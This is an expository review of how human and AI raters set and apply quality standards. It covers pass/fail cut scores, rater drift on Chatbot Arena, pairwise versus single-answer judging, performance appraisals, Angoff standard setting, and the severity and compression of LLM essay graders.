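To reduce the errors, Rho and Lee raised the cut as the number of answers grew. They first found hard prompts, for which the reward model put very few of 150 sampled answers above zero. If F(x) is the share of all answers to these prompts with a reward of at most x, the cut τ for N answers solves

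F(τ)^N = F(0).

The best of N answers to a hard prompt is then as likely to pass as a single answer would be with a cut of zero. For example, if 90% of answers to hard prompts score below zero, the cut for 16 answers is the score that only 0.66% of such answers exceed. In the experiment, the cut was 0.60 for 16 answers and 0.75 for 32. The system generated 16 answers, stopped if the best one passed, and otherwise generated 16 more.

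| Method | False acceptances | Acceptable answers turned down | Share of unacceptable picks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, cut at zero | 210 | 74 | 54.1% |
| Up to two rounds of 16, cut at zero | 225 | 73 | 54.0% |
| Up to two rounds of 16, raised cuts | 63 | 548 | 15.8% |

Raising the cutoffs reduced false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63, but the system also rejected more than seven times as many acceptable answers as before. Rho and Lee say they used 1,000 test prompts, but each row of their results adds up to 2,000, so the percentages are safer to rely on than the counts.

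The middle row shows that the reduction came from raising the cut. With the cut at zero, the same reward model and the same two rounds produced 225 false acceptances. The experiment therefore doesn't show that learning from rejections works better than other ways of setting a cut, such as asking labellers to pass or fail answers one at a time.

### When real voters reject both answers

The simulated labeller's threshold never moved, but rejecting an answer is an absolute judgment, and real labellers' thresholds differ. The second row of the earlier table could result from worse answers, or from the same answers rated by a labeller whose threshold is about 1.5 higher. Severity and context effects can therefore both return.

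On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, people see answers from two anonymous models and choose the left one, the right one, "tie" or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million of these votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. In 2024, which had most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the wins had no trend.

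If ties stayed at 19% of votes, a rise in rejections from 15.5% to 23.3% would lower every answer's reward by about 0.53 in Rho and Lee's terms. Answer A in the first row of the table would drop from +0.51 to just below zero. The later votes on the fourteen pairs came about five months after the earlier ones on average, so a developer who kept the cutoff at zero could start rejecting A within half a year.

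Harder prompts could also have caused the rise. Chen and colleagues didn't have the prompt text, but they had tags for difficulty and topic, and adjusting for these barely changed the result. On easy English prompts, rejections still rose by 1.30 points a month. Among voters whose votes spanned at least a month, individuals became harsher on the same models by 1.90 points a month. Voters who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

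This looks more like rater drift than a short-term context effect, because seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as AI improved, but their data can't distinguish this from voters becoming better at noticing flaws.

The drift also kept the rejection rate from showing that the models had improved. An average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of all comparisons in August 2024, up from 19.4% in May 2023.

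Unchanged models can be used to remove the drift. For each of 18 models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in rejections from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted this from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise in rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The correction keeps the standard where it was at the start, but it doesn't show that the starting standard was right. Users' needs may also have grown, so a developer who wants to know whether users are satisfied today should look at the uncorrected figure as well.

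### When the two answers are alike

Rho and Lee's formula also assumes that the noise in a labeller's impressions is independent across options. That assumption is doubtful when two answers come from the same model and resemble each other.

Suppose 60% of labellers would accept an answer if they saw it alone. Its reward is log(60/40), or +0.41. If they see it next to a near-copy instead, anyone who rejects the first answer will reject the copy too, so 40% still reject both, and the other 60% split evenly between the two. The formula then gives each answer a reward of log(30/40), or −0.29, which puts the original answer below a cutoff of zero even though most labellers find it acceptable.

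Rho and Lee consider independence a tolerable approximation. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found modest but clear departures from the Bradley–Terry model on Chatbot Arena. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. In a separate test, language models chose among three answers. When one answer was a near-copy of another, it took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, as in the example, although the effect was smaller within a single prompt.

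A developer can avoid the problem by asking labellers which answer is better and, as a second question, whether each one is acceptable. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar. The second question also shows whether the losing answer is acceptable. When a labeller picks A over B in the three-way choice, we learn that A was acceptable but not whether B was.

### Comparing new answers with known ones

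A labeller who compares a new answer with a calibration item can see the standard and doesn't have to remember it. If experts have agreed that an item just meets the standard, the developer can set its reward to zero, and the Bradley–Terry model then gives every other answer a reward relative to it. An answer that beats the item in 75 of 100 comparisons has a reward of log(75/25), or +1.10. A severe labeller is equally hard on both answers, so their severity doesn't affect which one they choose.

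Items that clearly pass or clearly fail are easier to find than borderline ones, but they don't show where between them the standard lies. Suppose a known pass beats a known fail 90% of the time, which puts them 2.20 apart in log-odds. A new answer that beats the known fail 80% of the time is 1.39 above it and 0.81 below the known pass. If experts put the standard halfway between the two items, at 1.10 above the known fail, the new answer passes.

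Items near the cut also give more precise results. With n comparisons and a win rate of p, the standard error of the estimated reward is about

1/√(np(1 − p)).

After 100 comparisons, this is 0.20 for an answer that wins half the time and 0.46 for one that wins 95% of the time.

*Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) combines ratings and pairwise comparisons of degraded images. It includes a reference image in the comparisons so that the final scores still measure quality relative to the original. But the original sets the top of the scale, and a developer who wants a pass mark needs a reference at the lowest acceptable quality.

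Chatbots are harder because each prompt needs its own zero point. A calibration item that answers one question can't easily set the standard for another, since a rater would have to decide whether a recipe is better than a piece of code. Experts can prepare a borderline answer to each prompt in a fixed test set, but not to prompts that users have just written. For those, letting raters reject answers is more practical, and the developer can use calibration items on a smaller set of prompts to check whether the raters' thresholds have moved.

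### Asking how much better an answer is

Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than the other. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that developers need this information to choose between models. Suppose model 1 corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model 2 has slightly better style on two others. Model 2 wins two comparisons out of three, but most people would prefer model 1.

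They prove that no method can always find the best model from such choices alone. For example, two developers could agree on which answer is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Both developers would make the same choices, so any training method would give them the same model, even if they want different ones.

The Bradley–Terry model estimates how much better one answer is than another from how often people choose it. But fixing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice would each make nearly everyone prefer the new answer, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also have only one comparison per pair.

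Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 judgments, and labellers said that giving an amount took about 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. In three experiments, they compared direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on choices, with a version that also used the amounts.

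- With real labellers and models that differed on only three prompts, the new version selected the model the labeller preferred in 90.3% of 401 trials, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 trials, and the new version was right in 92% of those.
- With simulated preferences, the new version produced answers with about 50% higher average reward.
- With real judgments and ordinary chatbot training, both methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the amount labellers would pay, the new version led by 56.7% to 52.8%. DPO did better where the difference was mainly one of style.

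The first experiment is the most convincing because it checks the selected model against people's choice between models. The weighted result in the third experiment is less surprising because the new version was trained to predict those amounts.

Money doesn't supply the missing zero point, though. Someone might pay $5 to replace a terrible answer with a poor one, or a good answer with an excellent one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that rewards in their framework can shift by a different constant for every prompt without changing any preference between models. Their method also divides each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which has the same weakness as WMT's z-scores if some labellers get pairs whose answers differ more.

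*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers the strength of a labeller's preference from indirect signals, such as how quickly they choose. In tests on synthetic data with simulated response times, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training using 61–83% of the data. The method also has a fixed point at zero, but zero means that two answers are equally good, so it can't serve as a cut score for acceptability.

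### Style can sway a comparison

Side-by-side judging makes small differences easier to see, including irrelevant ones. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four open-weight language models as judges. The researchers took the answer a judge had judged worse and rewrote it to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, without correcting its facts. The judges switched their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers in pairs, but only 9% when they scored them separately.

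Part of this gap may come from scale compression. A judge that gives nearly everything a 6 will seldom change its scores in response to style, but it will also miss real differences. In a set where both answers followed all the instructions, judges gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time but called a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. The identical scores were correct there, but in the earlier study GPT-5 gave tied scores to answers that really did differ. Pairwise judging seems to help when one answer is better, but it also seems to lead judges to pick a winner when neither is.

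Compression is only part of the explanation. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues made a faulty answer more assertive and compared it with one that followed every instruction. Separate scores still usually favoured the correct answer, but pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the fault was small. People also tend to favour assertive answers, but the experiment doesn't show how much the rating format affects their judgments. If a developer relies on calibration items, a confident but wrong answer could beat an item that just meets the standard. Matching the items' length and tone to those of the new answers would reduce this risk.

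### Side-by-side translation judgments

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) compared the formats by having the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways. The translators marked errors in one translation shown alone, marked errors in two translations shown side by side, and chose the better of two translations without marking errors.

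| Measure | Errors, one translation | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation | – | about 20% more | about 60% less |

Agreement on which translation was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose in both side-by-side formats but stayed fairly low. Unlike the language-model judges, the translators produced more ties when they saw two translations together.

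The gain in consistency was much larger. When two Chinese–English systems made the same error, translators marked it the same way 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% if they saw them together. For English–German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Consistency also improved between systems that never appeared side by side, which suggests that the format made translators more careful in general.

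Song and colleagues also conclude that side-by-side marking doesn't distort the absolute evaluation of a system, but their evidence is thin. They rely on one English–German system, GPT-4, which had a standardized error score of −0.29 when paired with one system and −0.31 when paired with another (lower is better). Both partners were slightly better than GPT-4 and similar to each other, so the context hardly changed. Standardization can also hide a general shift in how severely raters mark.

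The raw error counts suggest that changing the format could change which translations meet a fixed standard, such as having no major errors. In Chinese–English, translators marked 2,730 major errors when they saw translations alone and 3,502 when they saw them side by side, while minor errors fell from 10,545 to 6,277. In English–German, major errors fell slightly, from 2,518 to 2,344. The side-by-side judgments may well be more accurate, because when Song and colleagues reviewed a sample of Chinese–English segments, they found many accuracy errors that translators had missed when they saw each translation alone. But the translators did the single-translation work in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so their standards may also have changed in between.

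## Job appraisals: forcing raters to spread their scores

Employers have dealt with compressed ratings for much longer than AI developers have. Most companies ask managers to score their staff, and on a five-point scale managers rarely give a 1 or a 2. At one firm 82% of ratings were 4s or 5s, and at another 81% were 3s. Some employers respond by telling managers what share of staff should get each grade. Another remedy is to rate several people together, which is halfway between scoring and pairwise comparison. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tried both remedies on the language model GPT-5-mini.

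### Chief executives and job applicants

The model first rated the 2024 performance of every chief executive in the S&P 500 from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"). It gave no 1s and hardly any 2s, and 61% of its ratings were 3s. Rilke and Sliwka then told it to give a 1 to the worst 20%, a 2 to the next 20%, and so on, but it still gave only 0.2% of the executives a 1 and 3.4% a 2. Having it rate the executives in groups of five raised the share of 1s to only 0.8%, and the average rating went up.

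Nobody knows how good each executive really was, so Rilke and Sliwka also used job applications of known quality. GPT-5-mini wrote 540 short applications for three entry-level jobs, a fifth at each of five quality levels. A separate instance, whose prompt left out the levels, rated them using either the ordinary labels or the 20% bands. It was given either one application at a time or several for the same job.

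| How the model rated | 1s | 2s | 3s | 4s | 5s | Average error (points) | Misplaced by the best cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels, one at a time | 0.2% | 16% | 19% | 41% | 24% | 0.75 | 8% |
| Ordinary labels, in fives | 9% | 16% | 23% | 26% | 26% | 0.51 | 15% |
| 20% bands, one at a time | 10% | 9% | 12% | 40% | 29% | 0.68 | 10% |
| 20% bands, in fives | 19% | 15% | 19% | 24% | 24% | 0.53 | 17% |

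When raters used ordinary labels and scored one application at a time, their ratings averaged 3.7, although the applications' average level was 3.0. Only one of the 108 worst applications got a 1. The ratings were also compressed. On average, raters scored the worst applications 1.2 points above their level and the best 0.1 points below.

Both remedies spread the ratings, and together they brought the share in each category close to 20%. Only rating applications in groups of five clearly improved accuracy, which Rilke and Sliwka measured as the gap between an application's rating and its level. When the model was already rating in groups of five, adding the 20% bands spread the ratings further but didn't reduce the gap.

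### When the compressed ratings give the better cut

A smaller average error doesn't guarantee a better cut score. Suppose level 3 is the lowest acceptable level, and a developer knows enough of the true levels to choose the best cut for each method. The last column of the table, calculated from the published shares, gives the proportion of applications that would fall on the wrong side of the cut. The most lenient and compressed ratings do best, with 8% misplaced, and the most evenly spread ratings do worst, with 17%.

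When the model rated applications one at a time, it gave 89% of the level-3 applications a 4. Those ratings are a point too high but consistent, so a cutoff of 4 separates most level-3 applications from level-2 ones. When the model rated applications in groups of five with the 20% bands, level-3 applications got every rating from 1 to 5. One likely reason is that five randomly chosen applications include one from each level only about 4% of the time, so an average application may look good in one group and bad in another.

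The result depends on where the standard lies. If only levels 4 and 5 are acceptable, the ordinary labels put 17% of applications on the wrong side of the standard when they are rated one at a time and 14% when they are rated in groups of five, because the model gave most applications at levels 3 and 4 the same rating. The prompt for writing level-4 applications may have contributed, because as printed it describes level 4 as both the top 40% and the "second-worst quality tier".

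The same model wrote and rated the applications, so the levels also reflect that model's standard of quality. Rilke and Sliwka cite earlier studies in which people, too, gave more varied and more accurate ratings when they compared several employees, but the error rates in the table may not apply to people.

### The same grades for good and bad work

A forced distribution requires raters to give each grade to exactly 20% of each batch, whereas the model in these experiments could ignore the 20% bands. Suppose outputs need a quality of 60 to be acceptable, and a rater grades ten poor outputs and then ten good ones.

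| Batch | Qualities | Grades, from best output to worst | Passed by a cut of 4 | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 11 to 20 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Good | 81 to 90 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 10 |

The rater has used the whole scale and ranked every output correctly, but the grades are identical. The developer accepts four unacceptable outputs and rejects six good ones. Z-scores also remove the absolute standard, but a forced distribution removes it while the rater is still scoring, so nobody can recover it from the raw data.

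A quota could approximate a standard if the developer already knew what share of outputs was acceptable and drew each batch at random. Even then, small batches cause errors. If 40% of all outputs are acceptable, a random batch of ten contains exactly four acceptable outputs only a quarter of the time. In every other batch, passing the top four means failing at least one acceptable output or passing at least one unacceptable one. Larger batches reduce this problem, but the quota becomes wrong as soon as the model improves.

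### When a rating decides someone's pay

Managers may give narrow or generous ratings because they can't see the differences between people, or because they see them but prefer not to report them. In *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Kusterer and Sliwka (2023) separated these causes in an experiment. They paid 780 online workers to type out text from 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten timed pages. Another 780 people acted as supervisors, and each estimated what percentage one worker had got right. Each supervisor saw the worker's results on only one or four pages, and the distribution of all workers' overall results.

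In some groups, the worker earned a bonus of two cents for each point of the rating. In some, the supervisor lost four cents for a rating that was off by 10 points and a dollar for one that was off by 50. Workers' true performance averaged 42 to 43 in every group.

| Worker's bonus | Supervisor's accuracy pay | Pages seen | Average rating | Variance in performance that ratings predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
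| No | No | 1 | 43.2 | 18% |
| No | Yes | 1 | 42.6 | 12% |
| Yes | No | 1 | 51.5 | 8% |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 46.7 | 13% |
| Yes | No | 4 | 50.4 | 17% |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 45.6 | 26% |

Supervisors were not noticeably lenient without a bonus. The bonus raised ratings by about 8 points, and paying supervisors for accuracy removed roughly two thirds of that increase. A developer might see the same leniency from reviewers who know that their scores affect a colleague's pay. *Social Ties and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Breuer, Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) analysed call-centre data and found that supervisors of smaller teams gave higher ratings for the same measured performance. It may therefore help if reviewers don't know who built the system they are rating.

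The bonus made supervisors more lenient without clearly compressing their ratings. For each extra point in a worker's result on the page, the rating rose by 0.60 points without the bonus and 0.53 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out some compression. If the bonus only adds about 8 points to everyone's rating, the developer can keep the same standard by raising the cutoff by 8 points.

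That works only if the scale has room for the increase. These ratings averaged around 50 out of 100, which left room. On a five-point scale, a supervisor who adds a point to everyone turns a 2, 3, 4 and 5 into a 3, 4, 5 and 5, and no cutoff can separate the last two employees. Incentives to be lenient can therefore lead supervisors to bunch scores at the top of a short scale, even when they see every difference between employees.

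### Compression from too little evidence

The experiment also shows how careful raters can compress their scores for a good reason. Kusterer and Sliwka model a supervisor's rating as

rating = (1 − k)m + ks + g.

Here m is the average performance of all workers, s is this worker's result on the pages the supervisor saw, and g is generosity. Generosity grows with the worker's bonus and shrinks as accuracy pay rises. The weight k is

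k = nV / (nV + E),

where n is the number of pages seen, V is the variance of true performance between workers, and E is the variance of the noise in one page's result. With little evidence, k is small and every rating stays close to the average.

When Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the information from one page, its ratings implied a k of 0.525, almost exactly the best value. A worker who got 30% of that page right would receive a rating of 36, and one who got 70% right would receive a rating of 57. The 40-point difference in scores shrinks to a 21-point difference in ratings because one page is weak evidence, and some of the difference in scores is probably luck.

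These ratings are good estimates of performance, but they can understate how many workers meet a cut score. If the standard is 60% correct and performance follows a bell curve, about 13% of the workers reach it, but only about 6% would get a rating of 60 or more. Telling raters to spread their scores would raise the number who pass without showing which workers deserve to. Giving raters more evidence would help. With four pages instead of one, k should rise to about 0.82, and the human supervisors' slope did rise, from 0.49 to 0.72. A reviewer who reads only a sample of a long AI-written report has much the same problem as a supervisor who sees one page.

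With one page and no incentives, individual supervisors' ratings varied more overall than true performance did, with a standard deviation of 25 points compared with 16. Much of that spread was noise, because supervisors who saw the same result gave very different ratings. The ratings predicted only 18% of the variance in performance. A developer who checked only whether raters were using the scale widely would have missed this problem.

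GPT-5-mini was much more consistent. Telling it about the worker's bonus changed its ratings by less than 0.1 points, and its average error was about 9 points smaller than the supervisors' without a bonus and 13 points smaller with one. However, this task has a nearly exact arithmetic solution. The same model was lenient when rating the job applications, which have no such solution.

### Five points, ten or a hundred?

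Changing the length of the scale is another possible remedy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, covering tasks such as judging summaries, toxic language and answers to general questions. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart.

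Li and colleagues used the intraclass correlation to measure agreement between the students' and the models' average scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one group gives higher scores overall or spreads them more widely. It was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100.

The 0 to 5 scale's lead over the 0 to 100 scale is small for a sample of only 150 items. The 0 to 5 scale was best on four of the six benchmarks, but 0 to 100 was best for judging whether two sentences had similar meanings, and 0 to 10 was best for answers to general questions. It would be hard to justify a rule for all tasks from these results.

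These results are also weak evidence about compression among human raters. Students could give fractional scores such as 3.7 on every scale, so the 0 to 5 scale had as many possible scores as the 0 to 100 scale. The experiment therefore tested the numbers at the ends of the scale, not the number of categories. In earlier experiments, the number of categories affected how strongly a batch's mix of items shifted ratings. Averaging the scores of 12 students also hides whether any of them used only a narrow part of the scale.

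The students' agreement with one another is more relevant. The reliability of their average score was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 on the three scales, from shortest to longest. If these figures describe the average of all 12 students' scores, as their size suggests, a single student's reliability would be about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. A developer who relies on one rating per output would improve reliability far more by adding a second rater than by changing the scale.

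Range restriction also affects the comparison. The students' and models' averages differed by only 8.5% of the 0 to 5 scale for answers to general questions, yet the intraclass correlation was 0.517. For toxic language, the averages differed more, by 13%, but the correlation was 0.862. The answers were probably more alike in quality than the toxic and harmless texts, so small disagreements lowered the correlation more.

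### The case for pass or fail

A developer who only needs to know whether an output is acceptable could ask raters for a pass/fail judgment. AI Evals FAQ's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) argues that people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose a middle score to avoid a hard decision. It recommends tracking progress with several narrow pass/fail checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears in an answer.

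The main advantage of pass/fail ratings is that the rater places the boundary at the standard. With a standard of 60, even the best cut on rater B's whole-number ratings in the opening example misplaced 15 of every 100 outputs. If B instead passed everything above 55, only 5 would be wrong. But if B passed everything above 40, 20 would be wrong, and the developer couldn't correct this by moving a cut, because all of B's passes look the same.

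AI Evals FAQ also claims that 1 to 5 ratings need larger samples to detect differences than pass/fail ratings do. That can be true when raters use the points inconsistently. But if scores follow a bell curve, reducing them to pass or fail increases the number of ratings needed to detect a small difference between two systems, by a factor of about 1.6 when half of the outputs pass and about 2.9 when 90% pass. This loss of precision matters when a developer is ranking systems, but much less when they are accepting or rejecting a single output.

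High agreement on pass/fail labels can also be misleading. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), on the easiest cases, where all five human raters had agreed, a language-model judge matched the human label 93% of the time with two options but only 63% with a graded scale. Chance agreement is usually higher with two options, so these figures probably exaggerate the advantage of pass/fail labels.

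Removing the scale doesn't stop the standard from moving either. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, another model judged the same 100 replies as usable or not on four occasions. It accepted 57, 46, 49 and 52. Between the first two passes, 13 verdicts changed, all on borderline replies. Since the total fell by 11, 12 verdicts must have changed to "not usable" and one to "usable". If changes in either direction had been equally likely, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time, so the judge probably became stricter on the second pass. People may be more or less stable than this model, but we should expect their verdicts to change mostly on borderline outputs too.

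OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends collecting a pass/fail judgment from human reviewers as well as a numerical score. Comparing the two shows which scores each reviewer treats as passing. If one reviewer passes outputs they score 5 or higher and another passes only those they score 6 or higher, the developer can check a few disputed outputs to see whether the reviewers have different standards or just use the numbers differently. A reviewer who gives a 6 to both passing and failing outputs needs a finer scale near the pass mark, or should give only pass/fail judgments.

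## Essay grading: pass marks, calibration essays and model judges

Asking a reviewer for both a score and a pass/fail verdict shows that reviewer's own pass mark. An exam board needs a single pass mark for everyone, and examiners have developed formal procedures for choosing it. AI developers can use these procedures too, since a seven-point rating scale has no built-in pass mark.

### The Angoff method

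Many medical schools use the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, set out the steps:

1. The organisers choose judges who know the subject and the candidates, ideally 10 to 15 of them.
2. The judges agree on what a borderline candidate can do. This is someone who only just deserves to pass.
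3. For each question, every judge estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer correctly. For an essay, they estimate the average score borderline candidates would get.
4. The judges with the highest and lowest estimates explain their reasons, and everyone may revise.
5. The organisers add up each judge's estimates and average the totals.

Here is a small exam with three one-point questions and an essay worth six points.

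| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Essay | Total (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Judge 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Judge 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4 | 6.2 |

The pass mark is the average of the three totals, or 4.9. The totals for Judges 2 and 3 differ by 2.6 points, and 2 of those points come from the essay.

For AI outputs, a judge would predict the rating that a barely acceptable output would get. To do this, the judge needs to know how the raters use the scale. In the opening example, raters A and B give such an output 4.6 and 6.2. A judge who expects raters to use the whole scale might predict 4.6, and every output B rates would then pass.

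The pass mark depends heavily on who the judges are. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), ten faculty members independently judged the same 120 questions. Their pass marks ranged from 59% to 81% and averaged 69%. The students averaged 75% with a standard deviation of 15 points, so if their scores followed a bell curve, about 15% would fail at the lowest mark and 67% at the highest. Even the ten-judge average has a margin of error of about 5 points. Five language models, given the same instructions, also averaged 69%. This agreement is useful if the school trusts its faculty's standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is right.

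The judges' estimates can be compressed too. McLachlan, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, note that inexperienced judges tend to give estimates near 50% instead of using the full range. If a judge halves every estimate's distance from 50%, the judge sets the pass mark at 65% on an easy exam where borderline candidates would score 80%, and at 40% on a hard exam where they would score 30%. Training may not correct this. Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart (2023), in *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, cite research in which judges overestimated students' performance on hard questions and underestimated it on easy ones.

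### Choosing a pass mark from real work

For essays, Zieky and Perie prefer the Contrasting Groups method, which doesn't involve imaginary candidates. Judges read real pieces of work without seeing the scores and sort them into acceptable and unacceptable. The organisers then work out what share of the pieces at each score was judged acceptable. If wrongful passes and wrongful failures are equally bad, the pass mark should be the score at which half the pieces were judged acceptable.

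If a wrongful pass is r times as bad as a wrongful failure, the cut belongs where the acceptable share is

r / (r + 1).

With r = 2, that share is two thirds. Of three outputs at that score, one is unacceptable, so passing all three does 2 units of harm, the same as failing all three and rejecting two acceptable outputs. At any higher score, passing them does less harm.

This method suits AI developers because they have plenty of real outputs to sort. It also works when a rater uses only part of the scale, because the pass mark is set on the scores that rater actually gives. But it requires many judgments, since Zieky and Perie suggest at least 100 pieces in each group.

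There is no correct pass mark for either method to discover. Zieky and Perie point out that equally qualified panels will choose different marks because their opinions and values differ. A separate question, which data can help to answer, is whether raters then apply the chosen standard consistently. The measurement theorist Kane, cited in *Standard setting*, makes a related distinction between the standard, a boundary on the scale of true performance, and the passing score, a point on the scale of observed scores.

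### Twelve models grade the same essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli used 2,377 student essays to measure how consistently language models apply a standard. Of these, 977 were practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Graders score these essays on five criteria, for a total of up to 1,000 points. The other 1,400 were English essays on four assignments, and each essay had scores from two trained raters. Twelve models each graded the Brazilian essays three times. One provider then withdrew its model, so eleven graded the English essays.

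On the Brazilian essays, the models' correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points. These are six of the twelve:

| Model | Average score compared with humans | Correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
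| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

A school that picked the model with the highest correlation would get Opus 4.6, which was 147 points harsher than the human scores. Those scores come from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of how many people graded each one, so the human standard is uncertain. The 219-point gap is between two models, so it doesn't depend on the human scores.

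On the English essays, the two trained human raters' averages differed by 0.7–1.0% of the score range, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient of the eleven models was 15–33%. Comparing the extremes of eleven models with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but by a fairer measure, the standard deviation of severity, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much. All eleven models were harsher than the humans on all four assignments.

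Models were already grading essays more harshly than people in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024). On one set of essays, two human raters averaged 4.26 and 4.27 out of 6, while ChatGPT averaged 1.90 and Llama 3.62. Llama never gave more than a 4, so a pass mark of 5 would have failed every essay it graded.

Model judges of AI outputs vary just as widely. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 model-and-prompt combinations with people with experience in the relevant job. Both groups rated AI answers to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. The workers accepted 61.1% of the answers, while the model judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%. One judge's average rating was only 0.12 points above the workers', but it accepted 78.4% of the answers because its scores were clustered in a narrow range near 7.

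### Compression, or regression to the mean?

On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. This suggests that the models compressed their scores heavily, but Sunkavalli sorted the essays by human score, and errors in those scores can produce the same pattern without any compression.

Suppose differences in quality account for 70% of the variance in the human scores, and random error for the rest. The scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points. In a bell curve, the top fifth averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, or 252 points. Some of those essays got there partly by luck, so the group's true quality averages only 0.7 × 252, or 176 points above the mean. A model that scored every essay exactly at its true quality would look 76 points too harsh on this group and, by the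 same reasoning, 76 points too lenient on the weakest fifth. This effect is called regression to the mean, and it occurs because things selected for an extreme measurement are usually less extreme when measured again.

In this example, regression to the mean creates a swing of 152 points, more than half of the 278 Sunkavalli found. The real share depends on how reliable the human scores are. On the English essays, the two trained raters' scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.77. If the Brazilian scores are about as reliable, regression to the mean accounts for 116 to 192 of the 278 points. If quality explains only 45% of the variance in the Brazilian scores, regression to the mean accounts for the whole swing.

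A second human score solves the problem. For the English essays, Sunkavalli sorted by the first rater's scores but compared the models with the second rater. The second rater's errors did not affect the sorting, so that rater's scores regress to the mean just as an accurate model's would, and any remaining pattern comes from the models. On two of the four assignments, all eleven models still became harsher as quality rose. The median change on one of these assignments was 3.28 points on a 12-point range. The third assignment showed no such effect, and on the fourth the models became more lenient as quality rose.

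The compression is therefore real for some assignments, and a simple shift can't undo it. *LLM Judges as Raters* also gives reason for caution about similar findings elsewhere. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites one study in which machine marks clustered in the middle of the scale and another in which the machine was more lenient on weak psychology essays and harsher on strong ones. If the second study sorted essays by a single instructor's mark, some of its pattern is regression to the mean too.

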